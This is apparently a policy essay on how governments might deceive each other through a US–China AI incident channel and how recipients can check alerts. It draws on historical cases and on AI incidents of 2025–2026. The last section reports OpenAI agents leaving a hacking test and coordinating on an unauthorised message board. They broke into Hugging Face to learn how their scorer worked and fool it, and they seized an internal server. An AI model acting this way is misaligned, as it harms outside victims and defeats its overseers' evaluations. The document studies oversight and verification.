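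Even if the KGB had invented the idea, scientists in any country could have rerun the calculation. The recipient of a technical claim about AI can likewise test it without first working out why the rival made it.

### True alerts at a useful moment

A reporter could also gain an advantage without misleading its rival, by choosing when to send a true alert. It might wait until its own companies have repaired a flaw, leaving the rival's systems exposed for longer, or send the alert just before the rival releases a new model, when even a few days' hesitation would hurt.

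Delaying an alert is risky for the reporter if the hazard can spread to its own country. Suppose each week of waiting gains the reporter 1 unit but carries a 5% chance of a disaster that would lose it 30. The expected loss is 1.5 units a week, so waiting isn't worthwhile. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 0.6 and waiting is worthwhile. A reporter is therefore more likely to hold back an alert about a danger that would probably stay in its rival's country.

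The recipient can detect the delay by comparing dates. If the reporter's companies installed the repair three weeks before the alert, the recipient can ask why it heard so late. The delay may be innocent, since both governments depend on companies that may report late. Either way, the recipient should install the repair before complaining, because ignoring a true alert over its suspicious timing would add to the recipient's own losses.

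### An accident claim as cover

An alert can also protect its sender from blame. A state could use an AI agent to attack its rival's computers, then report that the agent had malfunctioned. It might avoid retaliation, keep whatever the agent stole, and get some credit for admitting the problem. The rival would have to believe that the agent acted without orders, which became more plausible after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 without being told to.

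The recipient can examine what the agent looked for, where it sent the data, and whether the developer changed anything afterwards. It can also learn more from several accidents than from one. Suppose the recipient thinks 10% of such intrusions are deliberate, and that a deliberate operation hits a military network 90% of the time but a runaway agent does so only 10% of the time. After one "accident" on a military network, the chance that it was deliberate is 50%. After a second, the chance that both were deliberate rather than both accidental is 90%. This assumes the two events are independent, but one faulty model could hit the same kind of target twice.

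Claiming an accident also means admitting where the attack came from, which attackers usually try to hide. The recipient may demand compensation or ask the reporter to shut the model down. If the reporter refuses, its account becomes less believable.

The attackers who hit the 2018 Winter Olympics tried instead to shift the blame to another country. On 9 February, around the opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that researchers later called Olympic Destroyer hit the Games' systems. Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, reported in *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* that the malware shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took down the website, so visitors could not print their tickets.

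Olympic Destroyer contained a hidden record of the tools used to build it, identical to one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. According to SecurityWeek, the record matched no other files in Kaspersky's database. But when Kaspersky's researchers investigated on site at a South Korean victim, they found details that did not fit Lazarus. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) reports that the North Korean attackers always protected their malware with passwords longer than 30 characters, while the password in Olympic Destroyer was "123". Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk said that whoever forged the record had counted on the forgery being very hard to prove.

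Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) noted that the code resembled the work of several groups, which might mean that someone had planted the clues. On 9 March, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) gave technical evidence of the forgery.

An American grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in October 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020) accuses two of them of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer and links the attack to the ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag. No court has convicted any of the six. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that the GRU tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers, according to CCDCOE's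 *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*.

Axios pointed out that wrongly blaming North Korea could have led to sanctions or even war. A skilled attacker could also forge the logs and files that AI agents leave. A recipient that finds one perfect match should check whether the rest of the evidence is consistent with it.

### A false cause for a real accident

The Soviet Union lied about the cause of a real accident in 1979. In April and May, people in the city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Estimates of the death toll range from 66 to 300, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. Soviet authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory, which would have been evidence that Moscow was breaking the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

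In March 1980 the Soviet news agency TASS published "A Germ of Lying", an article accusing Washington of psychological warfare and of stirring up the arms race, according to the National Security Archive, a US research institute. American intelligence analysts quickly dismissed the meat story, but nobody could disprove it because Soviet officials kept foreign investigators out of Sverdlovsk, a restricted military area.

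Some outside experts found the story credible. In April 1988, Soviet scientists presented some autopsy data at meetings in the United States. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had arranged the meetings, called the meat explanation "completely plausible", according to the National Security Archive.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led on-site investigations in 1992 and 1993, as the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk* describes. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, Meselson and colleagues (1994) mapped where the victims had been and reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, and the strip ran in the direction the wind had blown shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have caused.

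Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. Even so, some Russian officials still blame tainted meat for the anthrax outbreak, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.

A government that lost control of a secret military AI system might similarly blame a commercial model. The recipient would learn of a real danger but get the wrong cause, and its engineers might repair software that had nothing to do with it. Asking the reporter to explain every known detail of the incident would make the lie harder to maintain. Meselson's team made the same kind of check when it compared the meat story with the map.

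### Many alerts to wear the recipient out

A reporter could send more alerts than the recipient can check. Each one only has to be plausible enough to need an answer. Suppose the recipient can examine 20 alerts a year and, because its tests catch only half of all lies, needs to check 40% of alerts to deter lying. If it receives 60 alerts, it can check only a third of them, and lying becomes worthwhile again. The recipient may notice that few alerts hold up, or that new ones arrive whenever it answers the old ones. Sending so many alerts also makes the reporter's own serious ones easier to ignore.

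Russia's 2022 allegations about Ukrainian laboratories are an example, although Russia was accusing others rather than reporting a failure of its own. After invading Ukraine in February, it alleged that the United States was funding biological weapons research there, and assembled a dossier of more than 300 pages. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, found that many of the documents Russia called classified had been freely available online for years, some on the US embassy's website. Russia also treated the destruction of pathogens in Ukrainian laboratories as proof of a cover-up, but the scientists were following World Health Organization advice to prevent an accidental release during the fighting.

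Russia took the matter to the UN Security Council three times between March and May, then asked for a formal meeting of the members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. When the United States and Ukraine answered its questions in September, Russia raised new ones. On the first day of the main session, its delegates were already seeking signatures for a statement deploring the outcome.

Few governments believed the accusations. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, counted 42 states that rejected them, eight that thought Russia had raised questions worth answering, 12 that took no side and 25 that were silent. Only Russia claimed that the United States and Ukraine had broken the treaty. In October it asked the Security Council to set up a commission of council members that would report by 30 November. On 2 November two members voted in favour, three voted against and ten abstained.

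The campaign still disrupted the treaty's review conference a few weeks later. Sundelson, Gronvall and colleagues (2025) found in *Diplomacy disrupted* that the allegations took up 185 minutes, about 5.5% of the recorded time. Russia used 83.5 of those minutes, and the states rebutting it used most of the rest. Because decisions required consensus, Russia could block other countries' proposals on the grounds that its complaint was more urgent. The delegates could not agree on how to describe the dispute, so the conference dropped its whole review of how the treaty had worked since the previous conference in 2016.

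Blocked decisions did more harm than the lost speaking time. A channel between two governments would be less vulnerable if it could keep operating while a dispute was unresolved. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2022) repeated the allegations in a statement on 1 December, a month after losing the vote.

More openness might not have satisfied Russia either. It had made similar claims about a laboratory in Georgia, which experts and diplomats from 17 countries visited in 2018. Sundelson and colleagues report that the Russian delegation at the review conference dismissed such visits as arranged in advance by Western countries. Answering an accusation can still persuade other governments, but it will not stop an accuser that wants the dispute to continue.

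An honest complaint can also go unresolved. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. After the treaty's members met, the British chair reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because the matter was technically complex and time had passed. So a recipient should not assume that every unproven alert is part of a campaign.

### Technical details that misdirect research

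A reporter could waste the time of a rival's engineers by including in its alert a false explanation of a failure or a repair that does not work. This works only if the recipient trusts the technical details, probably because earlier ones were accurate. Engineers may quickly discover that a repair does nothing when they test it. A false theory about why models deceive their testers could take much longer to expose, since researchers would expect many of their experiments to fail anyway.

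The United States tried something similar with nerve gas. In Operation Shocker, an American double agent named Cassidy sold military secrets to a Soviet naval attaché suspected of working for the GRU. According to Spotter Up, a website about military subjects, he first won the Soviets' trust with genuine data from the American nerve gas programme. By 1964 he could steer them towards a nerve agent that the United States did not think anyone could produce successfully.

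The operation ran for 23 years and drew in ten Russian spies, according to Penguin Random House's description of David Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (2000). The description also calls the transfer of formulas a dangerous ploy that could have spurred Moscow to develop the world's most powerful nerve gas. These are popular accounts, and neither establishes that Soviet chemists wasted much effort.

The real secrets needed to make the deception believable may have helped the Soviet programme more than the false ones hurt it. A government that tried this with AI would have the same problem. A recipient would probably discover a false repair by testing it, but a recipient in a hurry might install it untested and leave a dangerous fault in place. The fault could hurt the reporter too if it later caused an attack on the reporter's networks.

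### Alerts sent to see what happens

A reporter could send an alert just to see how its rival reacts. It might learn how quickly officials respond, who makes decisions, and which systems they shut down first. This works if the recipient takes the alert seriously just long enough to respond. The recipient might become suspicious if the sender asks many questions about its response but can provide few details of the incident. The recipient can reveal less by acknowledging every alert the same way and keeping its precautions to itself.

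The recipient may see the test as preparation for an attack. In the early 1980s, American aircraft and ships carried out operations close to the Soviet Union, some of them designed to get past its early warning systems. A CIA study (1997) suggests that these operations contributed to Soviet fears of a nuclear attack. The study concluded that the fears were probably closer to genuine, though some Western observers dismissed them as disinformation.

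The American operations were military probes, not false alerts, but an alert sent as a test could be misread in the same way. The recipient might put its forces on guard, and the reporter might dismiss this response as a bluff.

### What the deceivers gained

The published coverage of the US–China channel describes no case of one state sending another a deceptive AI incident alert. The two governments were still only planning the line on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), so nobody could have misused it before then. Governments may have sent private warnings by other routes. The evidence therefore has to come from the older cases, none of which is an AI alert.

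| Case | What the deceiver gained | How long the deception lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Shocker | Drew out ten Russian spies; no proof of wasted Soviet research | 23 years for the whole operation |
| Nuclear winter (disputed) | Soviet claims added to Western fears, but the missiles arrived | The claim of independent confirmation lasted until about the mid-1980s |
| Sverdlovsk | Moscow avoided proof that it had broken the treaty | 13 years, until investigators arrived in 1992 |
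| Olympic Destroyer | Brief confusion about who was responsible | Doubts after five days, technical evidence after four weeks |
| Ukrainian laboratories | Delay and division at treaty meetings; little belief | Most states that took a position never accepted it; Russia kept repeating it |

Only Operation Shocker and the alleged KGB role in the nuclear winter theory were attempts to influence a rival's weapons programme, and neither is known to have slowed one. That is weak evidence about alerts in general, since historians can only study exposed deceptions.

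The Soviet government controlled the site and the medical records at Sverdlovsk, and its story lasted 13 years. In the Olympic attack, victims and private researchers held much of the evidence, and the planted clues failed within weeks. A government reporting a failure inside its own AI laboratories would be closer to the Soviet position. It could hide the cause of an incident more easily than it could persuade its rival to pause, so the rival should question a reassuring explanation as closely as a request to pause.

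## What past warnings between rival states show

An honest warning can also fail if officials lose it before it reaches the person who needs it, or if a leader refuses to take the call. Governments have warned their rivals about rockets, reactors and collisions for decades, and those cases are the closest evidence for how an AI incident line would work. The evidence has gaps, and *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the Russian record as fragmentary.

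### A rocket that Norway had announced

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the Northern Lights. Russian radar operators reported it to Moscow as a possible missile, although Norway had told Russia about the launch five weeks earlier.

The Norwegian foreign ministry had written to the embassies in Oslo on 21 December. Its letter named the rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, and gave a launch window of almost four weeks and the areas where the spent stages would come down. It added that no reply was necessary. According to the US European Command, the scientists had notified thirty countries, including Russia, but nobody passed the information to the Russian radar technicians.

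The most likely reason is a bureaucratic error, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018). But the letter may also have reached the right office without seeming important. Norway had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, and the letter did not mention that this one was much bigger, so an official could easily have taken it for another routine launch.

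The Russian radars could measure little more than the rocket's height and speed. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* why those readings matched a Trident, an American nuclear missile launched from submarines. The rocket's first two stages fell away below the radars' view. Its empty third stage coasted into view behind the fourth, about as far back as a Trident's discarded first stage trails the missile. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A warhead exploding there could have blinded the radars before a larger attack.

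President Boris Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russian satellites were monitoring the American missile fields and detected no launches. Forden and colleagues think this must have helped persuade Russian leaders that no large attack was under way. A former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, but Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) questions that judgment. EUCOM notes that accounts differ greatly on whether Yeltsin came close to authorising an attack.

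Norway's letter was meant to reassure, but an AI alert could go astray in the same way. The ministry didn't ask for a reply, so it couldn't discover that the letter had failed to reach the radar crews. If a sender required the recipient's duty officer to acknowledge each alert, and called again when no acknowledgment came, it would find out within hours that an alert had gone astray. The sender should also state how the event differs from routine ones, so that nobody files a serious alert with the minor ones.

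Even if the letter had arrived, the radar crews would have needed to check it, because a state planning an attack could announce a harmless launch as cover. Four years later Norway gave notice of another research launch. Russia also tracked that rocket with its own sensors, and a spokesman for its missile forces announced the same day that it posed no threat, according to Jamestown Foundation (1999).

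### Why American crews could dismiss false alarms

American early-warning systems produced 20,784 false indications of a missile attack from 1977 to 1984, according to the Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington. Of these, 1,152 were serious enough to need a closer look, about one every two and a half days.

Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described how crews sorted them. Staff at four command posts discussed each doubtful signal in a conference call. In 1979 and the first half of 1980 they held 147 such calls about possible threats to North America, as well as 3,703 routine ones. Four signals led to a more senior conference, which could include the country's top military officer:

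- a radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile
- somebody put simulated attack data into the live computer system
- Soviet forces fired four missiles in training, and one produced an unusual track
- a faulty computer chip sent out invented numbers

The last step was a conference with the president, and officers had never called one.

The faulty chip caused a false alarm on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. When his staff telephoned NORAD, which analysed the sensor data, its officers had no sign of any launch.

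The crews concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because no satellite or radar had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Engineers later found that the chip had been randomly inserting the digit 2 into a message that NORAD sent constantly to test its lines. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the missile counts would go.

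NORAD afterwards changed the format of the test message and installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which its officers had not been able to see before. Duty officers at Strategic Air Command were also told to compare the sensors' data with NORAD's under most conditions before alerting the bombers. An AI incident line will need test messages too, and the two governments could avoid this mistake by making them look nothing like an alert.

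The most useful protection against false alarms was a second sensor that worked differently. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while radars track the missile itself, so a fault or reflection that triggers a false alarm in one will rarely trigger one in the other. In three of four major false alarms, officers decided not to respond when satellites showed no sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

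Crews also knew that almost every alarm was false. Suppose that on a calm day one alarm in a thousand is real, while in a crisis officers already think an attack 10% likely. A second sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false signal 1% of the time. The table shows how much its reading changes the estimated chance of an attack in each case.

| Situation | Chance before the second reading | If the second sensor confirms | If it shows nothing |
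|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1% | 9% | 0.001% |
| Crisis | 10% | 92% | 0.1% |

Two sensors that both report an attack still leave one unlikely on a calm day, but the same readings make it almost certain in a crisis. American procedure worked in roughly this way. The supplement to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) cites the researcher Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and treated any two as grounds for high confidence. During high tension, one faulty sensor could therefore have been enough to produce high confidence in an attack.

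### What an AI recipient has instead

The recipient of an AI alert can sometimes check it against a second source. If an agent attacked outside servers, the victims' records are independent of the reporter's account, as the radars were of the satellites. The recipient can also adapt the checks that the crews used in June 1980 by asking whether the events follow a plausible order and whether the reporter told other governments the same thing.

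AI incident alerts have no equivalent of the 1,152 earlier alarms. Suppose one government has sent the other five alerts and four proved right. By the usual 95% standard, the sender's true rate of accuracy could be from about 28% to 99%. After 100 alerts with 80 right, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Only regular reports of minor incidents would produce that many alerts, and a government that is accurate about minor incidents might still be wrong about a grave one.

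Assuming a malfunction, as is the habit with nuclear warnings, would also mislead recipients of AI alerts. No nuclear-armed state has ever launched a nuclear attack on another, whereas AI agents broke into outside systems several times in 2026. An alert about such an intrusion therefore has a fair chance of being true even before anyone checks it, and a recipient that dismissed it as a malfunction would usually be wrong.

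On 9 November 1979, American computers falsely reported a massive Soviet strike after an officer ran a war-games tape on the wrong machine, according to UPI (2019). The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Jimmy Carter, but Washington rejected his message as inaccurate. Moscow could see that American forces had reacted but could not examine the computer or the tape. A government asking about a fault inside a rival's AI laboratory would be in the same position.

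### Chernobyl

The Soviet government sent no warning when a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The staff first suspected their own reactor, but similar readings at other stations and wind from the southeast pointed to a Soviet source. Swedish diplomats asked Soviet officials, who said they knew of no accident. That evening, about 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences.

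The Soviet delay in disclosing the Chernobyl accident made even accurate Soviet statements hard to believe. The Soviet government said that two people had died, which was correct at the time. But some Western news reports put the toll at 2,000, and Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, told Congress that the Soviet figure was preposterous. About 30 people died of the accident's immediate effects over the next few months, mostly from radiation sickness.

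Soviet scientists gave a long and apparently frank account at a meeting in Vienna that August, blaming mainly the reactor's operators. Many Western experts accepted it. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) safety advisers revised their own report and gave much more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly raise its power when operators inserted them to shut it down. Anyone with a detector could find the fallout, but outside experts had to rely on Soviet specialists for the cause of the accident, and they took six years to correct the account.

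In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident whose radiation has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, followed by details such as the assumed cause, the weather and the measured radiation. It must also name a contact point available at all hours.

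The convention sets no deadline in hours for reporting an accident, and the state where the accident happened decides whether the release could matter to other states. An AI agreement that asked each government to report incidents "of concern to the other side" would have the same weakness.

### The ruthenium cloud

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. No government reported an accident. The French nuclear safety institute, IRSN, combined the readings with weather data and in November traced the release to an area between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service then published September readings taken near the Mayak plant in the southern Urals, which reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. At one station, ruthenium levels were almost a thousand times the previous month's.

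Rosatom, the state nuclear company that runs Mayak, denied any accident. A Russian commission suggested that a satellite carrying ruthenium might have burned up in the atmosphere, but the IAEA knew of no such satellite. In 2019 a team led by IRSN's Olivier Masson published more than 1,300 measurements from 29 countries. The cloud contained almost nothing but ruthenium, which ruled out a reactor accident, and traces of a shorter-lived form of the metal showed that the spent fuel it came from was unusually fresh. The team concluded that a reprocessing accident at Mayak was the most likely source, which Russia has never accepted.

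Outsiders established that a release had happened, its approximate date and size, and probably the type of plant, but they got no admission or explanation of what went wrong. Russia had joined the 1986 convention, but its officials could have argued that they did not have to notify anyone because the levels over Europe were too low to be harmful.

The measurements worked because European governments had built their networks long before, mainly after nuclear tests and Chernobyl, so they didn't need Russia's permission or have to guess where to look. A government that wanted something similar for AI would have to arrange in advance for hosting companies and likely victims to keep the right records, because few would do so otherwise.

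### Calls that Beijing did not take

On 7 May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, who did not take a call from him until 14 May. The United States said its planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and had relied on outdated maps. A senior American diplomat presented this explanation in Beijing in June, and the Chinese government replied that it was unconvincing.

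Washington later paid $28 million for the damage to the embassy and $4.5 million to the victims' families and the injured, and the CIA dismissed one officer. This did not settle for Beijing whether the bombing was deliberate, because the maps and planning files were American. Admitting a failure makes an alert more believable when the recipient doubts that the failure happened, but China knew the bombing had happened and doubted that it was an accident.

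After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan on 1 April 2001, the American ambassador tried for hours to reach Chinese officials. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, recalls in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon*, "No one answered. It just rang." The two militaries talked about 24 hours later.

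In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, who declined. His ministry said Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for dialogue.

The equipment worked in these years. David Sedney, who negotiated the military line, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings, but said they would check with their leaders about anything sensitive. Under the 2008 agreement, a call on the line is a request for a later conversation, and the other side has 48 hours or more to answer. Chinese generals also can't speak for their government without a political decision, which takes time. Chinese leaders also suspect that Washington uses hotlines to escape the consequences of its own provocations.

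That suspicion has some basis in the cases. Each time, Washington wanted to discuss a confrontation or something its own forces had done, and none of the calls warned China of a danger to China. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a warning that criminals had stolen a powerful model. They are better evidence of how it would treat a call in which Washington admitted that an American company's AI agent had shut down a Chinese hospital, which Beijing might well hear as another excuse.

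The US and Chinese militaries talk in quiet periods. They held a crisis communication meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and a maritime safety meeting in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times (2026). But a communication line is most useful in tense periods, and China suspended a range of dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022.

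A written alert that contains the technical facts would avoid part of the problem, because the recipient's engineers could start checking them while its leaders decide whether to reply. Austin's request contained nothing that Chinese officials could use without agreeing to talk.

### Rules for questioning a report

Several agreements set out what a government may do when it doubts a report or suspects that another state has failed to make one.

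| Agreement | Who may ask | Time to answer | If the answer does not satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention (1986) | An affected state | Promptly, with no fixed limit | Consultations, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state has opted out |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | The World Health Organization (WHO) | 24 hours | WHO offers to help assess the event; if the state refuses, WHO may tell other governments what it knows |
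| Nuclear test ban treaty (1996, not in force) | Any member state, directly or through the treaty's Executive Council | 48 hours | Further questions, or a request for an on-site inspection |
| Vienna Document (2011), on military activity in Europe and Central Asia | Any participating state | 48 hours | A meeting within 48 hours, then a meeting of all participating states |

Under the health regulations, WHO can act on news reports and other unofficial sources. On 1 January 2020, after seeing a notice on a city website, it asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It repeated the request the next day, and Chinese officials sent details on 3 January, after the deadline, though the regulations set no penalty for lateness. On 14 January WHO passed on China's preliminary finding of no clear evidence that the virus spread between people, and six days later China confirmed that it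 did. An international body that relays a report it cannot check may make a mistaken reassurance more believable.

The test ban treaty goes furthest, because a state that is not satisfied with an explanation can ask for an inspection. It can base the request on data from the treaty's worldwide monitoring stations, its own intelligence, or both. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours, and at least 30 of its 51 members have to approve. If the Council judges a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the state that asked pay for it, which helps deter states from using inspections to spy. The treaty is not in force, so no state has ever used these rules. The United States and China have signed it but not ratified it.

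Seismic measurements have nevertheless settled one dispute between rivals. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya, but Russia said it was an earthquake. Seismologists used stations outside Russia to locate the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site, and a panel convened by the CIA agreed with Russia that it was not a nuclear test.

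The Vienna Document lets participating states ask each other about unusual troop movements outside normal peacetime locations. Ukraine used it in February 2022 to ask Russia about the forces gathering near its border. Russia did not answer within 48 hours and did not attend the meeting that Ukraine then requested. It invaded on 24 February. The procedure could not force Russia to answer, but it put the refusal on record for the other participating states.

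How much a recipient can infer from a missed deadline depends on how often an honest government would miss it. Suppose the recipient thinks 30% of a rival's alerts are inflated, and that a government that has inflated an alert answers detailed questions on time only half the time. If honest governments answer on time in 90% of cases, a missed deadline raises the chance of inflation from 30% to about 68%. If they do so in only 60%, because their companies are slow to provide logs, a missed deadline raises it to just 35%. Washington and Beijing would therefore gain little from a 48-hour rule until their own companies had to report faster than that.

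### Which parts would work for AI

The deadlines are easy to copy. A sensible rule for the US–China line would give each side 24 hours to acknowledge a request, as health officials have, and then 48 hours to give a first answer to technical questions. The rule would cover the recipient's questions about an alert and questions about an incident that the other side had not reported. The reply could be "we do not know yet" if it included a date for the next one.

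The later steps are harder to copy because they depend on other countries. WHO can go to other governments, Ukraine could go to the other participating states, and the test ban treaty has an Executive Council to vote on inspections. The US–China channel has only two members. A dissatisfied recipient could call for a meeting of experts, or ask a third country for records from its companies that were among the victims, but neither government has agreed to any such step.

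The largest difference between nuclear and AI incidents is physical evidence. Fallout and seismic waves cross borders whether or not a government reports them, and rivals can detect them as well as friends can. An AI agent that breaks into foreign servers also leaves traces abroad, though a skilled one can falsify logs. If a model deceives its testers inside a laboratory, there is no evidence abroad. The recipient of an alert would then be in the position of the Western experts in Vienna in 1986, who heard a detailed explanation of Chernobyl from the only people who had the records. Those experts could not safely recreate the accident to test the Soviet account, but a recipient with a precise enough description can try to reproduce a fault in its own models.

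## What outsiders could confirm about the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed an AI agent inside its servers and told the public within days. Another agent had got into an Australian government health portal in June, but officials there didn't know until the company responsible emailed 12 weeks later. Both agents belonged to OpenAI. These two well-documented cases roughly show how much a victim can establish without the developer's help. In three other cases, involving Anthropic and Google, the public has had to rely much more on what the companies chose to publish.

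### What Hugging Face could see for itself

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. The company wrote that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend, reached a limited set of internal datasets and taken several credentials. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know which model had driven the attack.

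Hugging Face, the victim, had established without the developer's help that something happened, roughly how far it went and that the intruder was an AI system. It used AI to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models could not do this because their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A government that wanted to check a rival's alert would also need a capable model ready, preferably one that the rival's companies could not switch off.

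*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's fuller reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered the actions from the agent's own logs, which were on an outside computing service the agent had used. An intruder that worked only from its developer's machines would have left the victim much less to study.

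### How the two companies made the link

OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service.

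Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The companies had gathered their evidence separately, so the match was strong confirmation. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability.

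If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face might still have traced the attack to OpenAI through the server name. But the trace would have shown only whose machine the attack came through, not whether an agent had escaped from a test or an employee had launched the attack.

OpenAI's August report also contained facts that no outsider could have found. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server and shut it down, but the tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. The July announcement mentioned none of these alerts. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, although Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack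 on Hugging Face* that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. People familiar with the investigation had given a similar account in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

### A motive that both companies got wrong

Hugging Face and OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. That was a reasonable guess, because Hugging Face was a likely place to find them.

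Independent reviewers reached a different conclusion on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. They came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

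Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce valid answers. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

Hugging Face could not have corrected the explanation from its own records, because they showed only what the agents had done, which fitted either motive. The motive matters for preventing a repeat, because a developer that thought its agents wanted the answers might just hide the answers better, and the tendency to deceive the examiner would remain.

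OpenAI corrected some smaller points itself. It had called one of the models "pre-release" but explained a week later that it was an internal prototype never intended for the public. It also disclosed that agents had used four accounts on four other services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure of public reporting as long as the company dates them. A government receiving an alert could also ask for dated corrections, so that it could see which claims held up.

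Two other companies could confirm parts of the account. The cloud provider Modal said that its platform was intact, although an agent had broken into a program that a customer ran there. JFrog makes the software that agents exploited to reach the internet, and its release notes list eight security flaws credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026). JFrog has its own customers to protect, so its agreement is stronger evidence than a second statement from OpenAI would be.

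### Reviewers who came by invitation

METR and Redwood saw the transcripts because OpenAI gave them access. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions.

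The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and investigation worked. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not verify it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the reviewers' text and allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. The reviewers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

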